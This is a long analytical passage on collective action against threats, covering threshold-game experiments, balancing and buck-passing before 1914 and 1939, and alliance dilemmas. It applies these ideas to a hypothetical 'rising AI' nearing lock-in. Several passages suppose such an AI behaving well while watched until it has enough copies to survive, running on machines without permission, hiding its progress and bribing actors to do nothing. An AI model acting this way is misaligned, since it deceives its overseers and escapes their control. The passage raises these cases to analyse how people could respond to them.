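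Their payoffs explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and everyone is about to buy 15. A student who drops one expensive chip saves €1, but the group then falls one chip short and the student loses €15. Keeping the promise is in the student's own interest, and everyone else can see that. The students still need assurance at the start, because no student can buy 150 chips alone, and buying any is pointless if nobody else does. Pledges provide that assurance, because a student who expects the others to keep theirs does best to keep their own.

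If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Since a disaster would cost each student €15, that reduction is worth €0.15 to each of them, and the chip also pays each of them €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns only €0.20 to its buyer, so no student gains by buying one. But the ten students together gain €2 from it, so the group would do best to buy all 200 chips.

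If nobody buys expensive chips, the group can buy at most 100 chips, which is the bottom of the range and gives no protection. A purely selfish student would then buy no cheap chips either, because each one returns only the €0.05 payment, half its price. In the experiment, though, only about three in ten students bought no chips, and over a third bought exactly ten, which was all the cheap ones.

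Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect, because the students still know what total they must reach to avoid the loss. Even a loss of €10 is much greater than the price of one more chip.

The same arithmetic suggests how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the range had been only 15 chips wide, each chip within it would have lowered the risk by a fifteenth, which is worth €1 to each student. That €1 plus the €0.05 payment is slightly more than the price of an expensive chip, so a student would again lose by dropping one once the group had reached the top of the range. The students would therefore need to know the threshold only to within about a tenth of its value. This is inferred from the payoffs; Barrett and Dannenberg did not test it in this experiment.

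### The unknown point of lock-in

Lock-in is a threshold of this kind, and nobody knows where it lies. Potential balancers also do not know how much harm a rising AI would do. If they behave like the students and expect the harm to be large, disagreement about its size will matter less than not knowing when it becomes irreversible. Applying the experiments to AI in this way is an inference.

The comparison is closest for pooled defence, where contributions add up as the chips did. If a government knew that a given total effort would prevent lock-in and that others would supply all but its own share, it would have good reason to supply that share. Without that knowledge, its contribution only makes lock-in slightly less likely, and most of the benefit goes to other countries.

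One actor can shut down the AI while it still runs on its developer's machines, so the opponents need one of them to act before lock-in rather than a certain total of contributions. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) with a known deadline, in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all. About 84 per cent of the groups succeeded, two thirds of them in the last moments. Opponents who knew the date of lock-in might likewise wait until just before it, and some groups would then act too late. If they do not know the date, they cannot tell when the last moment has come, and each month of delay appears to add only a small risk.

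Better monitoring might narrow the uncertainty, but the warning signs could be misleading. Barrett and Dannenberg mention fisheries, where many species collapse if their population falls below a critical level that nobody knows. Nobody can count the fish directly, and catches can stay high because some species crowd together as their numbers fall. A company that judged an AI by its observed behaviour could make a similar mistake if the AI behaved well until it had enough copies to survive.

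Governments could instead agree on a red line, such as the first discovery of an AI running on a machine without its owner's permission. This would tell them when to act, but it would not give them the incentive that the known threshold gave the students. The students kept their promises because they would lose €15 if they fell one chip short, whereas nothing in particular happens to a government when somebody crosses an agreed line. Barrett and Dannenberg note that climate negotiators wanted science to determine the threshold because a politically chosen one would not be credible.

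They recommend changing what countries lose by staying out of an agreement. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that do not join. If a country loses more from the restrictions than it gains by leaving the work to others, it will want to join as long as it expects others to. Countries that produce AI chips could likewise refuse to sell them to any state that does not inspect its data centres. That penalty would not depend on knowing the point of lock-in, but the producers would have to agree on it first and give up the sales.

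### What language models recommend

Governments increasingly use AI to support their decisions, so advice from language models could affect whether governments balance. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) on 100 alliance scenarios written by postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students. In each scenario, the model advised a country either to balance or to take one alternative, which was buck-passing, bandwagoning or maximising its own power. Varying the countries in the scenarios produced about 12,000 prompts.

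All seven models recommended balancing at similar rates, and balancing was the most common advice for each of the five main countries, the United States, China, Britain, India and Russia. The differences between the models were not statistically significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the least likely to recommend balancing to China, Britain and Russia, and more likely than the others to recommend buck-passing. Power maximisation was usually the rarest recommendation, except in Qwen2 72B's advice to China, the United States and India.

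Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the strong preference for balancing partly reflects their design, because every scenario offered balancing and only some offered each alternative. They tested only in English and say that questions of this kind have no objectively correct answer. The models' advice matches the view of scholars who expect states to balance, not that of the politicians Schweller described who expect them to bandwagon, possibly because the models learned from what scholars write.

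Developers have since replaced all seven models, so these results are weak evidence of the advice that governments would get in late 2026. The scenarios also dealt almost entirely with states. A model's advice on how to oppose an AI might differ, particularly if the AI were a copy of that model.

### From students to governments and companies

Experiments are good at isolating a cause. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups played for the same money under the same rules and differed only in what was uncertain, so uncertainty about the threshold very likely halved their contributions. According to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski accepts that real climate negotiations are much more complex than his game but is convinced that the game captures their basic interaction.

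The size of these effects outside the laboratory is harder to judge. A student risks a few euros, while a company that withdraws its main product may lose billions and a government may risk a war. Higher costs made volunteering rarer in Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three, but a threat to everyone's survival is a much stronger reason to act than a €15 loss.

Students also decide alone and with their own money, whereas managers answer to investors and ministers to voters. Even among students, those in Valencia volunteered more often than those in Amsterdam, but most of the difference disappeared once Kopányi-Peuker allowed for how many studied economics, since economics students volunteered less. If people who habitually think about costs and returns are less willing to volunteer, company boards could do worse than the average student group. Tabletop exercises with officials use participants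 more like the people who would decide, though they don't risk a real loss either.

The greatest difference between these experiments and facing a rising AI is that the students had no opponent. They knew the rules, believed the threatened loss was real and faced a fixed threshold, set either by chance or by the experimenters. A rising AI could hide its progress or offer some players a reward for doing nothing.

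## When states pass the buck and when they bind themselves to allies

The students in these experiments could fail their group only by giving too little. Great powers can also err by tying themselves too closely to an ally. Waltz traced both errors to systems of several great powers with roughly equal strength.

### Two errors with one cause

If two such powers are allied and one loses a war, the other must face their common enemies without its main partner. Neither can therefore credibly threaten to stay out of a war that its partner starts, however foolish the war is. Waltz's example was 1914. Germany could not let Austria-Hungary fight alone, because if that empire broke up, Germany would have no strong ally left on the continent. Russia could not stay out of a war between France and Germany, because a defeated France could no longer help to contain Germany.

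When there are several great powers, each can also leave the work of opposing a threat to another. In 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany that the peace settlement after the First World War had closed to the German army. The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, told the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, that this was an occasion for Britain to take the lead against Germany. As the danger grew, some leaders in London and Paris hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would hold each other in check or fight to exhaustion. Waltz added that the more great powers there are, the harder it is to tell who threatens whom and who will oppose whom.

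A superpower facing a single rival has neither problem, because its allies are too small to ruin it or to balance against the rival on its behalf. Waltz also thought that superpowers tend to overreact to events in distant countries, because each knows that nobody else will respond. Christensen and Snyder saw a tension between this and his view that such countries matter little to the balance of power. They resolved the tension by arguing that a superpower should practise limited liability, which means spending on a small ally only in proportion to what the superpower would lose if the ally fell. They attributed the Cold War interventions that went beyond this limit to domestic politics and mistaken ideas.

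Waltz wanted to show that a system of two great powers is more stable than a system of several. Both buck-passing and chain-ganging make the larger system unstable, so he did not need to know which error states would make. But his theory also relied on states learning from experience which policies are prudent, and Christensen and Snyder asked how states could learn anything if the same system led them into opposite policies. To answer this, and to predict what a particular government would do, Christensen and Snyder had to explain when each error occurs.

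### What governments believe about attack and defence

The political scientist Barry Posen had sketched an answer in a single paragraph of *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). He argued that before 1914, governments believed attackers had the advantage, so they expected war to be a light burden and thought their allies could easily be conquered. In the 1930s they believed defenders had the advantage, so they expected a long war and a heavy burden. Each state wanted its allies to carry that burden, and giving an ally a little less help than it needed did not seem dangerous.

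Christensen and Snyder built their theory by combining Waltz's argument with Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is milder when technology or geography makes conquest difficult. The combined theory makes a prediction for each of four situations.

| | Governments believe that defenders have the advantage | Governments believe that attackers have the advantage |
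|---|---|---|
| Several great powers | Buck-passing | Chain-ganging |
| Two great powers | Neither | Neither |

A government that expects attackers to win quickly thinks an ally left alone will lose before help can reach it. It therefore promises help in advance and commits its whole army at the start. A government that expects defenders to hold out thinks its ally can manage alone, at least for a while. It also expects a long war to exhaust the attacker, even a victorious one, and so expects to end up stronger by comparison if it stays out.

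The theory uses governments' beliefs about whether attack or defence had the advantage, because the actual advantage would have produced the wrong predictions. In 1914 machine guns and trenches favoured defenders, yet governments planned rapid offensives. By the late 1930s tanks and aircraft had made attack much easier, yet most governments expected another stalemate. Christensen and Snyder offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. People may expect the next war to resemble the last one, and European wars before 1914 had often been short. Alternatively, armed forces may prefer offensive plans when they are not under civilian control, which was much stronger in the 1930s than before 1914.

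The predictions also depend on what Christensen and Snyder call checkerboard geography, in which a state's neighbour is its enemy and the enemy's neighbour is its friend. France and Russia, on either side of Germany, fit this pattern. Christensen and Snyder say it fits less well where navies and air forces matter more than armies, as in East Asia.

### A rule for helping now or waiting

Christensen and Snyder put their argument in words, but it amounts to a calculation that a government could make about any threatened ally. The government should help now if

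(h − w) × L > C.

Here h is the ally's chance of holding out if the government helps now, and w is its chance if the government waits. L is what the government would lose if the ally fell, and C is what the government saves by waiting.

The table applies the rule to Russia in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1939, when each had to decide whether to help France against Germany. All the figures are invented for illustration. Each state would lose 100 units if France fell and save 15 by waiting.

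| Who decides, and what is assumed | France's chance with help now | France's chance if the ally waits | Gain from helping now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia in 1914, as its leaders believed: attackers win quickly | 80% | 40% | 40 | Help now |
| Russia in 1914, if defenders can hold out | 90% | 80% | 10 | Wait |
| Soviet Union in 1939, as its leaders believed: defenders can hold out | 95% | 90% | 5 | Wait |
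| Soviet Union in 1939, if attackers win quickly | 60% | 20% | 40 | Help now |

The size of the loss and the cost of helping are the same in every row, so only the beliefs about France's chances change the decision. In practice, those beliefs would also affect the other quantities. If Stalin expected even a victorious Germany to be exhausted by the war, he would have expected to lose less from the fall of France. With a loss of 60 instead of 100, the gain from helping in the third row falls from 5 to 3.

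The rule also accounts for the bottom row of Christensen and Snyder's table, limited liability. If a superpower would lose only 5 units from the fall of a small ally, raising that ally's chances of survival from 40 to 80 per cent is worth 2 units, and the superpower should spend no more than that.

But under the rule, belief in attack does not always lead to chain-ganging. If an ally is so weak that help would raise its chance of survival only from 5 to 15 per cent, the gain is 10 units, less than the 15 that helping would take, so the government should not help. Christensen and Snyder write as though states help each other more readily the more vulnerable they are, but that can be true only as long as help might still save the ally. British and French commanders in 1939 did not think that anything they did could save Poland, so their governments must have had another reason for guaranteeing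 it.

### Russia's hasty invasion of East Prussia

Germany's war plan shaped the choices of all the other powers in 1914. Its author, Alfred von Schlieffen, wanted to defeat France in a few weeks and then turn on Russia, which would need longer to assemble its army. An earlier chief of staff, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, had preferred to defend the border with France and make only a limited attack on Russia, a strategy that might have kept a Balkan war in the east. Schlieffen rejected this because he expected the French to break through a thinly held German line. Under his plan, any war with Russia would begin with an attack on France, and Germany would depend heavily on Austria-Hungary while most of its own army was in the west.

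If most of the German army marched west, Russia could pass the buck by waiting until France had worn it down, and some Russians recommended doing so. In March 1910 the Russian military attaché in Berlin told his French colleague that Russia would attack only after it had finished mobilising, two weeks later than France. He quoted Napoleon's principle of acting with all one's forces united. The French attaché replied that two allied armies should strike when their combined effect was greatest.

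After about 1911 the Russians came to share the French view that the French and German armies would attack each other at once and settle the campaign quickly. Russian planning documents began to mention the danger that France would be routed immediately and make a separate peace, leaving Germany free to turn east. In terms of the rule, the planners now expected France to fare worse if Russia waited.

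Russian officers resisted a tighter alliance with France while they thought that Germany would attack Russia first in a Balkan war. They accepted one once they had become almost certain that Germany would attack France first. This change is difficult to reconcile with the simpler explanation that states balance when they expect to be attacked next and pass the buck when they expect another state to be.

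In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilised, without waiting for the attacking units' supply trains. The Germans moved two army corps there from the west, which may have slightly eased the pressure on France at the battle of the Marne. They also encircled and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Some writers have blamed the disaster on French loans for Russian railways, arguing that France had bought the early offensive. The Soviet historian Valentin Emets found in the archives that Russia had not changed its strategy in return for the loans. He attributed the haste to the fear that the western campaign would end before Russia could influence it.

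France had bound itself to Russia in much the same way. In 1909, when Russia and Austria-Hungary clashed over Bosnia, the French gave Russia only tepid support. By November 1912, when Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army against Serbia, the French leader Raymond Poincaré was telling the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too. His defence minister, Alexandre Millerand, complained to the Russian attaché that Russia was responding too weakly. The Russians, who had just found that they had too few supplies to fight, were more cautious than the French. Christensen and Snyder conclude that French leaders feared being abandoned by Russia more than being entrapped in its quarrels. The political scientist Dominic Tierney, however, denies that 1914 was a case of chain-ganging.

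Britain, by contrast, could wait to see how the fighting went because it had the English Channel, the strongest navy in Europe and the resources of an empire. It sought a settlement with Germany until the last moment and then planned to send about four divisions. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, wanted Britain to have the strongest army when peace was made, which meant letting France and Russia do most of the fighting first. The British gave up this approach only in 1916, when French resources and morale were nearly exhausted and Russia seemed likely to collapse. Britain's caution fits the theory well, because the country that felt safest also made the most limited commitment.

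The belief in quick victory was wrong, as the western front settled into trenches within months and neither side broke through decisively for years. Christensen and Snyder argue that the crisis of July 1914 spread because governments underestimated how hard it was to conquer a state, and that this difficulty made the war last. Nobody knows whether France would have held without the Russian invasion. But if defenders were as strong as the trenches suggest, Russia lost an army and improved France's chances much less than Russian generals had expected.

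### The Czech crisis and the fall of France

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, and Britain and France agreed at a conference in Munich to let him have it. They were in a strong position. Czechoslovakia had thirty-four good divisions and formidable fortifications along its frontier, so Hitler would have needed most of his army to defeat it, and he planned to leave only eight divisions facing France. Christensen and Snyder put the French advantage there at seven to one. The Westwall, the line of fortifications behind the German troops, then consisted of 517 bunkers, some with concrete that had not yet set.

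In 1939 France went to war for Poland on much worse terms than it would have had a year earlier. Germany had taken over the Czech arms industry without a fight, the Westwall had 11,283 bunkers, and thirty-five divisions stood behind it, although only seven were of the best quality. *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda 2022) uses lower estimates of the French advantage but finds the same decline, from five to one in 1938 to two and a half to one in 1939.

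Christensen and Snyder attribute this reversal to a change in British policy. The French government believed it would lose a long war against Germany alone but win a defensive one with Britain fully mobilised. In 1938 Britain offered no help. In 1939 it guaranteed Poland and decided to enlarge its army, so the French could expect a substantial British force about six months after war began. Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, knew that Poland would fall, but he thought its resistance and the coming winter would give the British time to arrive. France's guarantee of Poland was therefore partly a way of getting Britain to share the burden of defending France.

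Britain and France each tried to shift the burden of defense onto the other. France had built the Maginot Line, a chain of fortresses along its German border, but did not extend it along the Belgian border to the sea. French leaders thought that an open route through Belgium would draw Britain into defending Belgium. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the British war minister, wanted to announce that no British army would ever come, so that France would have to finish the line. Most British officials disagreed, because German airfields in Belgium and the Netherlands would have threatened Britain. They wanted the French to fight there, and thought Britain would have to send a small army to persuade them.

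British leaders raised their contribution when they became less sure of France. After Germany had taken over Czechoslovakia, the chiefs of staff worried that the French might give up without firm assurance of British help. They now gave France a lower chance if Britain waited, so under the rule the gain from helping had grown. It grew only slightly, because they still believed that a modest force would be enough to strengthen French resistance. Pischedda notes that Britain enlarged its expeditionary force from two divisions to four between 1938 and 1939. Christensen and Snyder also give four for May 1940, which is probably too low, since Britain sent more troops over the winter. Either way, the French had not drawn in nearly as large an army as they needed.

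Stalin hoped to leave most of the fighting to France and Britain. As early as 1925 he had said that if war came, the Soviet Union should join last and tip the scales. During the Czech crisis his diplomats offered to help Czechoslovakia if France did too, but this would have left most of the fighting to France. France would have had to attack the Westwall at once, while the Soviet Union had no border with Germany or Czechoslovakia, and neutral Poland would have kept most Soviet troops away from the Germans. In March 1939 Stalin declared that the democracies were unquestionably stronger than Germany, and he warned that the Soviet Union would not pull their chestnuts out of the fire. He also believed that defence would be effective, because one of his generals, Dmitry Pavlov, had returned from the Spanish Civil War and convinced him that massed tanks could not make rapid breakthroughs.

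Germany defeated France in about six weeks in May and June 1940. Nikita Khrushchev, then a member of the Soviet leadership, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin asked, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" Christensen and Snyder think that if Stalin had foreseen France's quick defeat, he would probably have attacked Germany while it was fighting France, as Russia did in 1914. They point out that at the end of both 1913 and 1939, a war between Russia and Germany was likely in the long run, a German campaign against France would almost certainly come first, and Russia had reason to delay for two or three years while its army grew. The main difference they find is that Stalin had more faith in defence than Russia's leaders had in 1914.

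They dismiss two other explanations of Stalin's choice. Communist Russia and democratic France distrusted each other, but so had tsarist Russia and republican France, which still became close allies. An independent Poland between Germany and the Soviet Union made military cooperation with France harder, but Stalin still left the fighting to others after he and Hitler divided Poland in September 1939 and their armies faced each other. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because by then Stalin had signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler and was gaining territory from it.

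Faith in defence can deter an aggressor as well as help one. In the late 1880s each of Germany's opponents looked impregnable, so Germany attacked nobody. In the late 1930s the threatened states had more faith in defence than Hitler did. They chose not to attack Germany while its army was busy elsewhere, and he attacked them one at a time. By 1941, 40 per cent of German steel came from outside the country's 1937 borders. Even Hitler had expected only a limited victory in France, but he just needed to be confident that he could defeat the next country, whereas Schlieffen had to ask whether Germany could beat all of Europe in one campaign.

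### Power and the map

Beliefs may not fully explain the difference between 1914 and 1938. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer relates buck-passing to the distribution of power and to geography. According to *The Best Defense*, a review of the book in The National Interest, he considers buck-passing more common than balancing, whereas other realists think balancing is the usual response to a state that seeks to dominate. All of them expect bandwagoning to be the rarest response, except among states too weak to do anything else.

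Mearsheimer divides systems of several great powers by whether they contain a potential hegemon, a state strong enough to have a chance of dominating the region. If there is none, he expects threatened states mostly to pass the buck, because the rising power's neighbours can probably contain it. If there is one, its neighbours may fail to contain it, so he expects states to join forces against it, though reluctantly. A state that borders the rising power has more reason to balance than one protected by the sea or another country. Britain, behind the Channel, could leave the first part of a war to others and step in only if they were losing, a policy known as offshore balancing.

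These conditions explain British behaviour in both wars without reference to beliefs about attack and defence. They also partly explain the change in Russian behaviour, since Russia bordered Germany in 1914 but not in 1938. By a count that Pischedda takes from Schweller, Germany's share of all the great powers' capabilities rose from 14 per cent in 1934 to 24 per cent in 1939, while the combined share of Britain and France fell from 19 per cent to 18.5. Mearsheimer's theory implies that opposition should have stiffened as Germany gained power, and in 1939 Britain and France finally promised to fight.

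But the same growth in German power should have pushed Stalin towards the allies, and instead he made his pact with Hitler that August. Explaining that choice seems to require knowing how long he expected France to hold out. A government that feared Germany could still wait if it expected France to last for years, but not if it expected France to fall in weeks. Power and geography therefore help to explain which states could wait, and beliefs about attack and defence help to explain why some waited too long.

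### Estimates made to fit the policy

Christensen and Snyder concede that in the French case the wish to pass the buck often shaped claims about the strength of the defence, rather than the reverse. During the Czech crisis Gamelin told French politicians that an attack on the Westwall would be "a modernized Somme", a reference to the 1916 battle that caused around a million casualties for little gain. That same month he told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint offensive would surely succeed, because the fortifications were unfinished and Germany lacked trained reserves and raw materials. Alexander Cadogan, a British official who was present, concluded that the French wanted to make a token attack, draw Britain in and then retire behind the Maginot Line. Gamelin also predicted that the Germans would easily get through the Czech fortifications, which were much stronger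 than the Westwall.

French officials also stressed the power of attack when it suited them, for example by pointing out how easily German aircraft could bomb Paris. Christensen and Snyder conclude from this that the wish to pass the buck shaped the estimates. They find something similar in Britain, where the military writer Basil Liddell Hart first urged the country not to send a large army to the continent and only later worked out why defenders could stop tanks.

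They nevertheless argue that France had some real faith in defence. A French government that wanted only to avoid casualties would have let Hitler turn east, where its own estimates placed his main ambitions, and would never have guaranteed Poland. Instead, it risked becoming Hitler's next target to gain British help, which made sense only if it believed that France and Britain together could hold him. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on one decision that could have had other motives, such as a sense that Hitler had to be stopped somewhere.

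The theory is better supported as an explanation of why Russia helped in 1914 and waited in 1939 than as an explanation of French policy. Gamelin was speaking to people whose decisions he wanted to influence, so his statements are weak evidence of what he thought. The Russian planners who feared a French rout were writing for their own army, and their fear led them to accept a risky offensive, when confidence in France would have given them an excuse to wait. Stalin's surprise is also useful evidence because he had nothing to gain from it, although the only source is a memoir that appeared thirty years later.

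Christensen and Snyder acknowledge that interwar leaders may have avoided tight alliances simply because they thought such alliances had caused the First World War. They found little evidence for this explanation, but add that it was not a major focus of their research.

### The difficulty of measuring an advantage

To use the theory, we need to know whether attack or defence has the advantage, or at least which one governments think has it. The political scientist Jack Levy pointed out in 1984 that this is hard for scholars to measure and no easier for policymakers. The same weapons and railways can support either conclusion, depending on who uses them and where. Schlieffen, for example, knew that modern firepower helped entrenched defenders and that railways helped a country defend its own territory. But he thought that an army could march around trenches, and that railways would allow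 Germany, in the centre of Europe, to defeat its opponents one after another.

The advantage can also shift between offense and defense within months. France would have found it much easier to attack Germany when 517 bunkers stood in its way than when 11,283 did, although tanks and aircraft hardly changed in that year. It therefore makes little sense to say that either offense or defense had the advantage throughout the 1930s. The rule above avoids some of this difficulty, because a government needs only to estimate how likely a particular ally is to hold out against a particular attack. That is still hard to estimate, and for a rising AI there is no previous war to base the estimate on.

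It also matters whose defences are strong. Confidence in an ally's defences makes a state less willing to help, because the ally seems not to need it, but confidence in its own defences can make it more willing. Chamberlain gave way at Munich partly because he had an exaggerated fear of German bombing. Afterwards he moved spending from bombers to fighters, and by the middle of 1939 he thought that an air attack on Britain would probably fail. This made it less frightening to guarantee Poland. In terms of the rule, better air defences at home reduced the expected harm from helping now. Christensen and Snyder mention this case and suggest that effective missile defences might likewise make future governments more assertive. But their table does not distinguish between these two kinds of confidence, and it predicts buck-passing among several great powers whenever governments believe that defenders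 have the advantage.

The theory has also had few independent tests. Christensen and Snyder built it to explain why 1914 and the late 1930s turned out differently, so its success in explaining them is weaker evidence for it than a correct forecast would be. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, judges that defence has the advantage in the region and forecasts that American allies there would be more likely to pass the buck than to chain themselves together if the United States and China came into conflict. Only such a conflict would test his forecast. Christensen and Snyder also doubted that their argument would carry over easily to a region where navies matter most.

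### Was Britain buying time?

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, question whether Britain passed the buck at all, arguing that it meant to oppose Germany itself, but later. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected an eventual war. These leaders believed that the military balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by 1936 and that rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade. They made concessions, a policy known as appeasement, to postpone the war until then.

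The timetable of rearmament supports the view that Chamberlain was buying time. According to The National WWII Museum's *Sympathy for the Neville*, the cabinet set up a committee on defence needs in November 1933, and a white paper of early 1935 estimated that Britain would not be ready to fight Germany until 1939 even if it began rearming immediately. The political scientist Christopher Layne also holds this view, but thinks Chamberlain hoped a stronger Britain could deter Germany and avoid war altogether. *When states appease* traces appeasement to a conflict between the need for security and Chamberlain's political reasons to spend at home.

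The year after Munich helped Germany more than it helped Britain and France. By Pischedda's figures, the German air force grew by 179 per cent in that year and the British by 91. Germany went from three armoured divisions to six, while Britain and France still had none of a similar kind. Chamberlain worried most about the bombing of Britain, but this would have been very difficult in 1938 because German fighters could not have escorted the bombers without bases in France or Belgium. The historian Williamson Murray concluded that a war in 1938 would have been long but would have destroyed the Nazi regime with considerably smaller losses than the war that began in 1939. This is a judgement about a war that never happened, but most of the military comparisons support it.

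Mearsheimer attributes the mistake to British leaders' belief that the balance would move in their favour. Pischedda thinks they hardly compared the two sides' future strength. He calls the error competition neglect, the habit of concentrating on one's own abilities and paying too little attention to competitors'. He gives the example of film studios, which release their biggest films on the same holiday weekends because each considers how good its own film is and forgets that the others are doing the same. He argues that British leaders asked whether Britain would be stronger in two years, when they should have asked whether it would be stronger relative to Germany. His study of British policy in 1937 and 1938 supports this explanation over miscalculation.

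Buying time and buck-passing are compatible, though. Britain could afford to wait only if France was still standing when British rearmament was complete. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, wrote in early 1938 that policy rested on the assumption that France could hold out without a British expeditionary force, and he was sure that events would prove it false. The fighters Britain built in the time it gained protected British cities, but only a large army could have helped to save France, and Britain was slow to raise one. So Britain did arm against Germany, as Ripsman and Levy say, but it left most of the land war to the French.

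## How allies draw one another into wars, and how often

A state deciding how firmly to commit itself to an ally risks facing its enemies alone if it promises too little, and having to fight over the ally's quarrel if it promises too much. Britain kept its commitment to France small in the 1930s, while France promised in 1912 to follow Russia into a war that Russia itself was hesitating to start.

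### The alliance security dilemma

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Glenn Snyder (1984; not Jack Snyder, Christensen's co-author) analysed the choice between firm and loose commitments to an ally. An ally abandons its partner by failing to help when needed, and entraps it by pulling it into a fight over interests the partner does not share. A firm commitment makes abandonment less likely, because an ally that feels secure has less reason to look for other friends or settle with the enemy. But it makes entrapment more likely, because the ally can take risks expecting a rescue. A loose commitment has the opposite effects.

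The table shows the choice for a state whose partner tends to pick fights.

| | Firm commitment | Loose commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Partner fails to help when needed (abandonment) | Less likely | More likely |
| Partner starts a fight and pulls the state in (entrapment) | More likely | Less likely |
| State's influence over the partner | Weaker | Stronger |
| Enemy attacks the partner unprovoked | Less likely | More likely |
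| Enemy feels threatened and becomes more hostile | More likely | Less likely |

The state would therefore like to seem firm to its enemy and uncertain to its partner. A government could warn the enemy in public and urge caution on its ally in private, but private messages leak, and vague ones are easy to misread. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, faced this problem in July 1914. He refused to promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral or to guarantee support to France and Russia. Snyder notes that historians disagree about whether Grey could have prevented the war by taking a clear position.

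The difficulty of the choice depends on how much each ally needs the other. Snyder judged that France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so France promised more to tighten that alliance. He also judged that Britain needed France more than France needed Britain, so France could press Britain for a firmer promise. When allies are very unequal, according to Peh, Park and Paik (2026), the weaker usually worries more about abandonment and the stronger about entrapment. The dilemma was milder in the Cold War because the countries of western Europe could hardly leave NATO for the Soviet side, and the United States could hardly abandon them to the Soviet Union. Snyder thought this was a major reason why NATO's members quarrelled so persistently.

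Loose commitments also have drawbacks. Leppo surveyed South Korean citizens in *Crafting Commitment* and found that an unreliable partner reduced their trust in an alliance and made them want less military integration.

### Why a guarantee can make an ally bolder

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. *Time Consistency and Entrapment* (Benson 2012) applies the idea to alliances, where a promise of help can deter an enemy but also encourage the protected state to act aggressively.

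Suppose that a small state and a larger neighbour dispute a province worth 100 units to each of them, and that each would lose 20 units by fighting, whoever won. Alone, the small state would win 30 per cent of the time. War is then worth 30 − 20 = 10 units to it, so it accepts a compromise that gives it 40. If a great power promises to fight on its side, its chance of winning rises to 70 per cent. War is then worth 70 − 20 = 50 units to it, so it rejects the compromise, and it has no reason to consider the great power's losses.

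The outcome depends on whether the neighbour believes the promise. War against both opponents is worth only 30 − 20 = 10 units to the neighbour, so it does better to offer slightly more than half the province. The small state gets a better deal and nobody fights. In *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue that moral hazard can improve security this way, because an aggressor may leave a target alone if an ally's help has made the target readier to fight back. But if the neighbour doubts the promise and sticks to its old offer, war follows, and the great power has to fight or break its word.

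The great power can reduce this danger by promising help only if the neighbour attacks. The small state and the neighbour would then each get only 10 units by starting a war, so the small state takes the compromise and the neighbour has no reason to attack. Benson argues in *Constructing International Security*, the book to which his chapter belongs, that the best commitment sometimes promises help only against specific hostile acts, and at other times leaves both the ally and the adversary unsure whether help will come.

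Governments have used the conditions in their alliance treaties to stay out of wars. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914 but remained neutral that August, arguing that the alliance was defensive and that its allies had attacked. In 2020 Russia declined to help Armenia against Azerbaijan. As *How to Entrap Your Protector* recounts, the Russians pointed out that their treaty covered only Armenian territory, while the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh.

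Keeping commitments vague has been a less dependable way to avoid being drawn into an ally's war. When China shelled the Taiwanese islands of Quemoy and Matsu in 1958, the United States had deliberately left its commitments vague so that Taiwan could not pull it into a war. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* uses the crisis to show the limits of this policy, since leaders may still intervene for fear that inaction will damage their credibility.

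The risk of emboldening an ally also makes a promise of support more believable. A state that did not intend to fight would not want to encourage its ally to take risks, so its enemies have reason to take a statement of support seriously. Trager (2024) builds a theory of diplomatic signals on this effect in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*. The effect works even if the state has spent nothing on the alliance and has no reputation to protect.

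### Did Austria-Hungary drag Germany into the war?

Chain-ganging can happen even when a state knows exactly how reckless its ally is. Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that the theory of chain-ganging is logically flawed and that the First World War, its standard example, is not a case of it. He draws on research into how allies restrain one another and into the war's origins.

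Research on restraint has raised a problem for the theory, which is that allies depend on each other. If Germany needed Austria-Hungary, Austria-Hungary needed Germany at least as much, because it could not fight Russia alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that Austrian leaders valued a victory over Serbia at 10 units and expected to lose 100 if they had to face Russia without Germany. They would attack only if they put the chance of German desertion below about 9 per cent, so Germany could restrain them just by leaving them in some doubt about its support.

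In early July 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II promised the Austrian ambassador full support, and German officials then urged Vienna to act quickly. A year earlier, Austria-Hungary had held back from attacking Serbia after Germany declined to support an attack. German leaders therefore had reason to think that they could restrain Austria-Hungary again. Some historians, most famously Fritz Fischer, have concluded that Germany wanted the war. Glenn Snyder, who used the decade before 1914 to illustrate the alliance dilemma, acknowledged this research.

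Defenders of the theory reply that Germany needed Austria-Hungary to survive, and they are probably right. Snyder thought that Germany could hold its own against Russia as long as Russia had not conquered Austria-Hungary first. Refusing support in 1914 might also have led Austria-Hungary to start looking for other allies, since Germany had already restrained it once.

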